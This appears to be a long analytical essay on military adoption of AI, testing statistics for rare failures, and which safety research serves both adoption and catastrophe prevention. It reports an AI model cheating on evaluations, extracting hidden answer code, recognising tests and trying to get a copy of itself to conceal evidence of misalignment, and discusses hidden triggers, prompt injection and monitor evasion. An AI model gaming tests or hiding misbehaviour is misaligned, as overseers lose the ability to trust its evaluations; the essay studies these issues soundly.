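Officials have sometimes wanted much higher standards for language models. In 2023 Craig Martell, then in charge of AI at the Pentagon, thought a chatbot telling staff how to use a new battlefield technology needed to be right 99.999 per cent of the time, according to Public Citizen. Less than three years later Claude was helping to choose targets, with no public evidence that it met such a standard. The Navy published guidance limiting the use of language models, but Foreign Affairs reports that its stated reasons were security vulnerabilities and leaks of sensitive information.

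In 2026 the Pentagon moved to exclude Claude, a model its commanders were using in a war, because Anthropic insisted on limits to the model's use for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was not about reliability, so a more accurate Claude would have been in the same position.

### The wait for certification

Kane and Chaudhry report that the security certification for government networks, called an "authority to operate", can take 12 to 18 months. If the supplier of the convoy agent's model releases a new version every three months, the approved version will be four to six releases behind by the time the division can use it.

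This is a serious obstacle to adoption, but it has little to do with whether the agent plans good convoys, because the certifiers are checking whether the software is secure. A secure agent that planned badly could pass, and perfect reliability would not shorten the wait. Congress has put two remedies into law: continuous authorisation, and reciprocity, under which one service accepts another's approval. Kane and Chaudhry consider reciprocity still largely aspirational. Both remedies are procedural and require no discovery about how AI works.

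Officials also seem able to move faster when they badly want something. On 1 May 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of authorised suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This suggests that the usual wait is partly a matter of priorities, although authorising a supplier does not approve every program that someone might build on its models.

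### Operators who distrust it

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer read nine scenarios in which nine features varied at random, including the system's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers and warns that it does not represent the US military.

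Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Human control mattered about as much, with trust at 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. Regulation, especially international regulation, raised trust. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

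This gives Premise 1 some support, since officers trusted precise systems more. But on average they leaned towards trusting even the least precise systems, which scored above the midpoint of the scale. The systems in the survey were also imaginary. The officers knew how precise each one was, but the convoy commander doesn't know how precise her agent is, and she has seen it send fuel trucks towards a destroyed bridge.

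Officers may also support a system they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported another experiment from the same month at the same colleges, which measured trust and support separately. For AI that makes tactical decisions under machine oversight, support was higher than trust by a statistically significant margin. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their own preferences. Such an officer might well approve the convoy agent and then ignore its plans, but neither experiment measured what officers do with a system once they have it.

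War probably makes people less choosy about the tools they use. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, as saying that necessity had been "the mother of invention" in getting his service to use available machine-learning tools in combat.

### Whether safety warnings hold back useful tools

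Some analysts think exaggerated warnings are part of the obstacle to military adoption of AI. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter and a co-author call some claims about AI safety "overblown". Their example is a set of studies in which off-the-shelf language models, asked about international crises, escalated unpredictably, often to nuclear war. In their own counter-study, simple additions to the prompt, such as "be cautious", significantly reduced the escalation. They expect purpose-built military systems to do much better still. They warn that extreme scepticism could stall vital technology and give an advantage to less scrupulous competitors.

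If they are right, some distrust of AI is a mistake that better information would correct, without any improvement in the AI. But their result also gives a cautious officer reason to worry, because a model that becomes much less warlike when someone adds two words is very sensitive to wording, and a tired officer in a crisis may choose the wrong words. The article describes the stalling of useful tools as a risk but names no tool that safety warnings have delayed. Language models were used in the war with Iran despite the escalation studies.

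Panter also criticizes some AI companies for marketing their models as ready to replace intelligence analysts, even though the models invent facts and the Pentagon is short of clean, secure data. He wants the Pentagon to evaluate suppliers' claims itself and to introduce systems in phases. He blames the Pentagon's slow early progress on old purchasing and oversight procedures and a lack of technical expertise.

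### What reliability research would fix

Premise 2 is that investment in reliability removes the obstacle to adoption. If researchers made the convoy agent perfectly reliable and could prove it, the commander's staff could stop replanning its routes, but the agent would still need somewhere to run. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's own computing facilities take 6 to 18 months to accredit, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. The division would also need engineers, who wait most of a year for a security clearance. It might not be allowed to train the agent on its own supply records, because the Pentagon often pays for a system without securing the rights to the data. Getting the authority to operate would take as long as before. Some of these delays can overlap, but more reliable AI would not shorten any of them.

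The Pentagon's trouble with evaluation is partly a research problem. The Pentagon relies on its suppliers' benchmarks and lacks good methods for testing general-purpose models that change every few months. Researchers could develop those methods, but the Pentagon would need its own staff and computers to apply them, and it recently cut its main office for operational testing.

The board that the January 2026 strategy created can waive contracting, hiring and testing rules. The Pentagon still missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It has not explained why, and unreliable models may have contributed. But if those rules had been the main obstacle to adopting AI, waiving them should have made more difference.

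Research is most likely to help where a system fails in new conditions or where operators have good reason to distrust it. Robustness research could, for example, reduce the number of labelled images that Maven needs to work in a jungle. It is less certain that research can make AI reliable enough for unsupervised safety-critical work. Carchidi thinks current research on language models is not heading towards the reliability such work needs. He wants the government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules, but he admits that this approach also seems unlikely to succeed.

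### Breadth and depth of use

Breadth of use means how many people use a system and in how many places. Maven's 20,000 users were at most about one per cent of the Pentagon's personnel. Kane and Chaudhry fear that adoption of newer AI will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices, but they mostly blame shortages and delays that have little to do with reliability. Unreliability limits breadth mainly when a system moves to new surroundings, as Maven's models did in the Philippines.

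Depth means how much of the work people let the system do without checking it. Here the premise is much stronger, and the best evidence comes from Ukraine. Ukraine badly needs weapons that work, and according to an interview in GZERO Media, it has no regulation limiting military uses of AI. Yet the interviewee had heard from every branch of the Ukrainian military that they did not trust the technology yet, so humans had to stay in the loop. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly reports significant progress in partial autonomy, but says full autonomy remains an aspiration and human oversight is still critical in decisions to attack. Since no regulation limits autonomy, distrust is a likely explanation for keeping humans involved. This also fits Lushenko's finding that American officers trust fully autonomous systems less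 than those that share control with people.

But people can also end up checking less even if the system is no more reliable. GZERO Media reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that Manson thinks the ability to verify its work is eroding with little notice. Republic World reports that in exercises 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers divided those decisions equally, each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision. Premise 1 therefore still holds as a claim about what people knowingly hand over to AI, especially where they have enough time to check the system's work.

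## What testing for use can show about rare disasters

According to premise 3, the investment that makes AI usable also lowers catastrophic risk. Much of that investment would pay for test and evaluation, and the tests that matter to a user mostly cover ordinary work. The convoy agent's 98 per cent success rate may be good enough for a normal day if the commander's staff catch most of the bad plans. But a catastrophe would more likely come from a situation that testers had rarely or never seen, and the commander can infer almost nothing about such situations from that rate.

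The Pentagon wants better tests than exercises like hers. Its Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for a system that checks each new model against the needs of particular missions as soon as the model is released, Peck reports in Military Times. The system would simulate failing networks, attack models with hostile prompts, and compare teams of people and AI with people or AI working alone. Such testing would probably improve the commander's decision a great deal. How much it would reveal about catastrophe depends on how many trials testers need to rule out a rare failure.

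### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases and that the trials are independent of each other. The chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen *n* successes and no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a record became surprising. By convention, a record is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so they solve

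(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure, is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but testers cannot claim that without other evidence. If the convoy agent produced 200 perfect plans, the bound would be 1.5 per cent. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million. At 200 plans a day, testers would finish 30,000 trials in five months and 3 million in 41 years.

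A failure rate of one in a million plans may still be too high. If 100 army units each asked an AI agent for 100 plans a day, it would produce 3.65 million plans a year, and about three or four of them would fail. An army could perhaps accept that if each failure meant losing a convoy, but not if each one could start a war.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. This is the best case, because real cars will sometimes kill someone. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would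 have to drive for about 400 years.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of testing would be enough to measure them. A test programme could therefore show whether the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but leave it quite uncertain whether they kill fewer. Similarly, the commander's exercises can show that the agent rarely wastes fuel, but not that it will never do something much worse.

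Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) started from requirements such as the limit for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

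If a tester starts with no opinion about a system and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). This chance is one half when *s* equals *t*, so a tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. A tester who already has strong reasons to trust the system can use a shorter test, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons.

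Littlewood and Strigini also describe tests of a command and control system in which testers repaired each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. Testers tend to find common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

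A problem for premise 3 is that spending on testing can remove most of the obstacle to adoption while leaving nearly all the rare faults in place, because the common faults are the ones that put users off.

### Why cheap trials do not solve the problem

Testers can run many trials of software at once, unlike with cars. A large enough computer might run the convoy agent 3 million times in a week. But someone has to check whether each plan is bad, and if that takes an officer ten minutes, checking 3 million plans would take 250 officers a full year. Another program could do the checking, but it would only find the kinds of fault its developers had thought of.

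The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that in 1993 nobody could predict it in one environment from tests in another. War is a new environment, and it adds an enemy who looks for failures. An input that causes a disaster might turn up once in a million random cases, but an enemy who discovers it can use it repeatedly. The rule of three applies only when nobody is choosing the cases to cause harm.

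Strictly speaking, each new model also resets the count of clean trials to zero. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much less reliable this can make a program. If the Pentagon adopts new models within 30 days of release, as its January 2026 strategy requires, testers who wanted 3 million clean trials of each would have to run 100,000 a day. Evidence about the old version still has some value if the new one is similar, but nobody had a good way to measure how similar two programs are.

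Finally, running the same few scenarios repeatedly does not produce independent trials. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hundredth run of a task mostly repeats what the first few runs showed, so testers learn more by adding different tasks than by running the same ones again.

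### How errors compound

When an agent's task has many steps, a small error rate per step can become a large one for the whole task. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, an agent completes about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 99.9 per cent success per step, it completes about 90 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of them, it needs about 99.99 per cent success per step, and by the rule of three, testers would need to see about 30,000 steps without an error to demonstrate that.

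Agents often do better than this calculation implies because they can notice and correct their mistakes. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that models complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Some mistakes can't be undone, however. An agent can correct a draft route, but it can't recall a truck that has already driven into a minefield. The simple multiplication is therefore most accurate for irreversible steps, which are also the most dangerous.

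### What evaluators measured in 2026

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR records how long human experts take to complete each of its tasks, which are mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

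Both thresholds are useful for following progress, but a commander would hardly accept an agent that failed one time in five. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed similar trends, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to be growing similarly. This is a reasonable guess, but growth in the 50 per cent horizon cannot show whether a model fails once in 10,000 attempts.

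According to The Decoder, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, and only five of them were at least 16 hours long. If a model solved all 228, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent by the rule of three. If it solved all five of the longest, its failure rate on tasks of that length could still be as high as 45 per cent by the exact formula.

By mid-2026 the best models had reached the limit of that suite. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

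| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. For a military user, counting cheating as failure is clearly sensible, since a plan that only scores well won't deliver any fuel. But testers can only count the cheating they detect, so a supplier's impressive score may partly reflect how hard they looked.

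METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the new round, METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful.

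Models do best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a decision about whether to move ammunition towards a border. Benchmark results may also overstate performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based partly on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

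Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured reliability more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, involving skills such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer service requests. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some tools fail.

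Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its outcomes are just as consistent. A commander can work around that kind of failure. If she knows that an agent always fails at planning river crossings, she can plan them herself.

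Over the 24 months, accuracy improved a great deal but reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The small gain in reliability seems to conflict with METR's view that greater reliability made longer tasks possible. The two groups probably meant different things by reliability. METR likely meant fewer uncorrected mistakes during a task, whereas the Princeton group tried to measure reliability separately from how often a model succeeds.

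The newest models broke rules less often, which is good for users. But Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave safely 99 per cent of the time, cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent, and still have a good average. They also did not test the agents against adversarial attacks, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. An official who funded work to improve these reliability scores would get more usable agents but no assurance about the harms that premise 3 concerns.

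### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in service as it does in tests. If it can tell the two apart, the rule of three gives an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests. A tester might think there is a one in a hundred chance that the convoy agent plans carefully when it recognises an exercise and differently when it doesn't, and that otherwise it is safe. She would expect a clean record in either case, so even 3 million perfect trials would give her no reason to change her estimate.

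This can happen even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone. Exercises tend to have familiar place names, tidy reports and round numbers. A model that developers train and test on exercises could learn habits that depend on those features, and nobody would see how it behaves without them until it was in use.

In its June evaluation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR did not report that the model behaved better because it recognised a test. Much of the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents to METR, including attempts by the model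 to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

This makes good results hard to interpret. A procurement officer who sees incidents fall from 50 to none may be right to approve the system, but he would see the same numbers if it had become better at hiding them. METR says that a traditional evaluation before deployment cannot settle the matter, because evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An army that buys access to a finished model usually won't have that. METR's own access was also limited. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication, and METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

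### Evidence beyond trial counts

Engineers nevertheless use software in nuclear power stations and airliners without first testing it for a billion hours. Advocates of the adoption argument can reply that assurance also comes from how a system is built, from releasing it in stages and from monitoring it in service. Reliability funding could pay for all three.

The most convincing part of this reply is structural. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that rule out assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Designers must therefore add separate safety mechanisms. An army could put a small, simple program between the convoy agent and the trucks to block any large movement of ammunition towards a border until a general approves it. If the agent wrongly orders such a movement once in 1,000 plans, and the blocking program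 fails once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together once in a million, provided that the failures are independent. To support those figures, testers need only about 3,000 trials of each part without a failure, instead of 3 million trials of the whole system.

But independence is difficult to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, using several versions together improved reliability much less than independence would predict. Inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the others. CNAS's suggestion that agencies buy from at least two developers has the same weakness, especially if the developers train their models on much the same text. A blocking program without a language model should share fewer faults with the agent. It might also be simple enough for engineers to prove that it follows its specification,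 although a proof can't show that the specification covers every dangerous order.

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, and a tester had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

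In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add that a safety argument needs an agreed level of acceptable risk. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have agreed on no comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of borrowing terms such as "safety case" while loosening their meaning. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. On their view, the commander should not approve the agent just because it makes fewer mistakes than her tired staff.

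Staged release limits the harm from a failure, and this benefit doesn't depend on statistics. If one division uses the agent for a year before the others get it, a bad failure during that year harms only that division. The year also produces realistic trials, although peacetime use reveals little about how the agent would perform in war. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a related criticism of Kalra and Paddock. It argues that people put a car on the road only when they already have reasons to trust it, so the useful question is how much each safe mile adds to those reasons. Even with this approach, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

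Monitoring helps because near misses are more common than disasters. If a disaster requires both a dangerous order and an officer who fails to stop it, the army can count the dangerous orders that officers do stop and use that count to estimate how often a disaster would occur. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use with revealing incidents. Monitoring works less well for a disaster with no visible warning signs, or for a system that conceals them.

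Years of use can show that a system is very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States ran complex software and reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, but they then had a large outage on 15 January 1990. A telephone company can recover from a failure like that, but if a system could cause a catastrophe, its first failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

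## Which safety research serves both aims

Staged release and monitoring limit the damage a flaw can do but do not remove it. An official who accepts the adoption argument can also fund research that changes how AI systems behave or reveals more of what happens inside them. Whether premise 3 holds for this research depends on which projects the official funds.

Research helps adoption if its results would lead the convoy commander to let the agent do more of the work. It helps prevent catastrophe if its results would make mass death, a major war or a loss of control less likely. Most research does a little of both, so this section sorts it by its main effect.

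### Eight lines of research

*Adversarial robustness* is resistance to inputs crafted to make a system fail. Researchers search for such inputs, train the system on the ones they find, and build filters to catch others. An enemy might plant a road report with a hidden instruction telling the convoy agent to send all the fuel south. Similar work can stop a *jailbreak* in which a user talks a model into helping with a biological weapon.

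A system has *calibrated uncertainty* when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it rates 100 roads as 90 per cent likely to be open, about 90 should be open. Researchers compare confidence with outcomes and adjust the model to close the gap. If the convoy agent marked 20 of its 200 exercise plans as doubtful, and those 20 included three of the four bad plans, the staff could catch three quarters of the bad plans by checking a tenth of the total. Calibration would also help a model that had to judge whether troop movements meant an attack. But a model could be perfectly calibrated about roads and still have bad aims, because calibration concerns facts about the world.

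Interpretability researchers trace which internal parts of a model cause an output, for example by altering a part and seeing what changes. A commander could use this to find out why an agent chose one road over another. To guard against catastrophe, researchers can also use it to look for hidden aims without relying on the model's behaviour, which may change when it detects a test.

Someone who tampers with training data can plant a *hidden trigger*, such as a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda for universities, warns that altering a trivially small number of files can be enough. Armies have good reason to look for triggers, because an enemy could plant one to set off on the first day of a war. The search is similar for a model that developed bad aims by itself, since it might also behave well until some condition was met.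 But a tool that finds planted triggers could miss one that nobody planted.

Research on monitoring and shutdown produces programs that watch an agent's actions and can block them, pause the agent or take away its tools. With a good monitor, a commander could let the agent send routine orders by itself. The monitor might also be the only thing that stops an agent that is working against its operators, provided the monitor's designers expected the agent to try to evade it.

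Tests for deception put a model in a situation where lying would help it and compare what it tells people with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asked models for their beliefs and then pressured them to contradict those beliefs. None of the models it compared was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. These tests matter more for preventing loss of control than for encouraging adoption, because a well-hidden lie does not discourage users. A commander would want to know if her agent lied about a convoy, but users mostly notice bad routes.

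A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Security engineers limit who can reach the weights and how much data can leave the machines that hold them. These limits keep powerful models from terrorists and hostile states, and make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside machines. They do little to improve convoy planning, though an enemy with a stolen copy of the planning agent could use it to predict routes.

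Finally, developers train models to follow instructions by showing them good answers or using human feedback. Without this training, the convoy agent would hardly be usable. The training prevents some accidents, since a model that misunderstands an order can do harm, but it can also make a model more useful to a malicious user.

| Line of research | Placement | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
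| Adversarial robustness | Serves both | Only if it covers malicious users as well as planted inputs |
| Interpretability | Serves both | Only if it finds real causes of behaviour |
| Detection of hidden triggers | Serves both | Some methods may miss triggers that nobody planted |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Serves both | Only if designers assume that the agent may resist |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Mainly adoption | Shows users what to check, but reveals nothing about aims |
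| Training to follow instructions | Mainly adoption | Rewards behaviour that people can see |
| Tests for deception | Mainly catastrophe prevention | Users rarely notice the problem |
| Security of model weights | Mainly catastrophe prevention | Barely changes how well a system works |

### The hardest placements

Interpretability research serves both aims only if its explanations are true, because a false explanation can still persuade the commander. DARPA wants systems that automatically explain a model's behaviour to people in different jobs, but it warns that these could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead to over-trust. A display that gave a plausible but false reason for every route would increase use of the convoy agent and make its faults harder to find. DARPA also wants researchers to establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress.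 Those findings can be tested, because someone who has found the real cause should be able to predict what the model will do in a new case.

Research on adversarial robustness may not serve both aims, because the commander and the public face different attackers. The commander's enemy plants text in the reports that her agent reads, whereas a terrorist using a chatbot gives it instructions directly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the same 18 models on both problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first at avoiding harmful tasks (0.89 out of 1) but second from last at resisting planted instructions (0.32). Mistral-Large resisted planted instructions well (0.81) but tied for last on harmful tasks (0.24). The scoring may explain some of this, because a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe, which raises the scores of weak models. Even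 so, a programme that tested only for planted instructions could leave models open to misuse by their own users, in which case it would serve only adoption.

Training a model to follow instructions does not necessarily serve both aims, because people can reward only the behaviour they see, and alignment also covers what a system does unobserved. DARPA's agenda describes a related failure called *goal misgeneralization*, in which something a model learned works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. Research on that failure would serve both aims. Companies mostly pay for a different activity, rewarding models for answers that users like.

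### Safety scores that follow capability

Placements like these rest on argument, and researchers seeking grants can argue that almost any work is safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) instead proposed measuring whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and standardised the scores on each test. Then they calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is the sum of its standardised scores, each multiplied by that test's weight. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models.

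Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is the same, and −100 per cent means it is reversed. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so a "safety" benchmark above that level is hard to tell apart from another capability test.

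| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Probabilities close to what happened | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
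| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called *safetywashing*. The figure for biological weapons is less surprising given that the benchmark counts knowledge as danger, so a more knowledgeable model has to score worse.

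The Brier score and the RMS calibration error both claim to measure calibration, yet they are near opposite ends of the positive range. Suppose that a model is right in a share *p* of cases and always gives its confidence as *c*. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. The second shrinks as an already accurate model becomes more accurate. A convoy agent that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. One that is right 95 per cent of the time and reports 90 per cent confidence is slightly miscalibrated but gets a better score, 0.05. An official who paid for better Brier scores could therefore get a more accurate agent whose confidence was no more useful for deciding which plans to check.

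Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or hidden triggers, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. Their figures therefore provide almost no evidence about three of the four lines of research that serve both aims.

Later researchers mostly found that models do not behave better as they become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* reported a correlation of −0.599 across 27 models between the computing power used for a model and its honesty under pressure, although larger models knew more facts. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measured how readily models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its standing in a popular ranking of chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the worst behaved, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but behaved much better.

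Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, found that a score for static knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks. Across 21 models, the score correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but this weakened to −0.16 across 40 models. They call the analysis exploratory. It is arguably weak evidence that capability makes conduct worse, but nothing in it suggests that buyers can get good conduct simply by choosing a more capable model.

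In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One common test of social bias produced a ranking closer to that of a reasoning test than to those of other bias tests. An official who makes "better safety scores" the goal of a programme has therefore not yet specified what the programme should improve.

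### Whether alignment research raises capability

High correlations like these suggest that more capable models score better on safety tests because of their capability. They do not establish the strong claim, that alignment research makes AI more capable. When a larger model gives better answers to moral questions, its size has improved its score, and nobody has shown that research on ethics made it larger or smarter. The negative correlations do not refute the strong claim. More capable models were more sycophantic, but a method that eliminated sycophancy might still make them more capable.

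A proper test measures the same model's capability before and after a safety method is applied. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes fairly close. The researchers changed the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it was running, and its honesty score on the MASK benchmark rose from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. The gain was largest on facts that the model knew or had been given, and smaller on statistics. This is a safety gain without a larger model, but the benefit named in the title is only that the model still writes coherently. That would put the alignment tax near zero, whereas the strong claim needs it to be negative, meaning that the safety method improves capability.

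Rosenblatt and Berg's claim that alignment research accelerates capability is most plausible for training models to follow instructions, where human feedback made products better. Even there, the benefit to an army is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that chat models, which developers have tuned for conversation, had a calibration error 11.5 per cent higher on average than base models. Training that pleases customers may therefore make a model's confidence a worse guide to which plans a commander should check. There is little reason to expect work on hidden triggers, monitoring or weight security to improve general capability at all. The claim is thus true of some safety research but unsupported for most of the research that matters for preventing catastrophe.

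### Where public money adds most

The strong claim also weakens the case for public money, because companies already have a commercial reason to pay for research that makes models more capable. Suppose, using invented figures, that they spend $1 billion a year on instruction following and $10 million on detecting hidden triggers. A $10 million government grant would increase spending on the first by 1 per cent or double spending on the second. Ren and colleagues similarly say that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers may do better to work on problems that growth won't solve.

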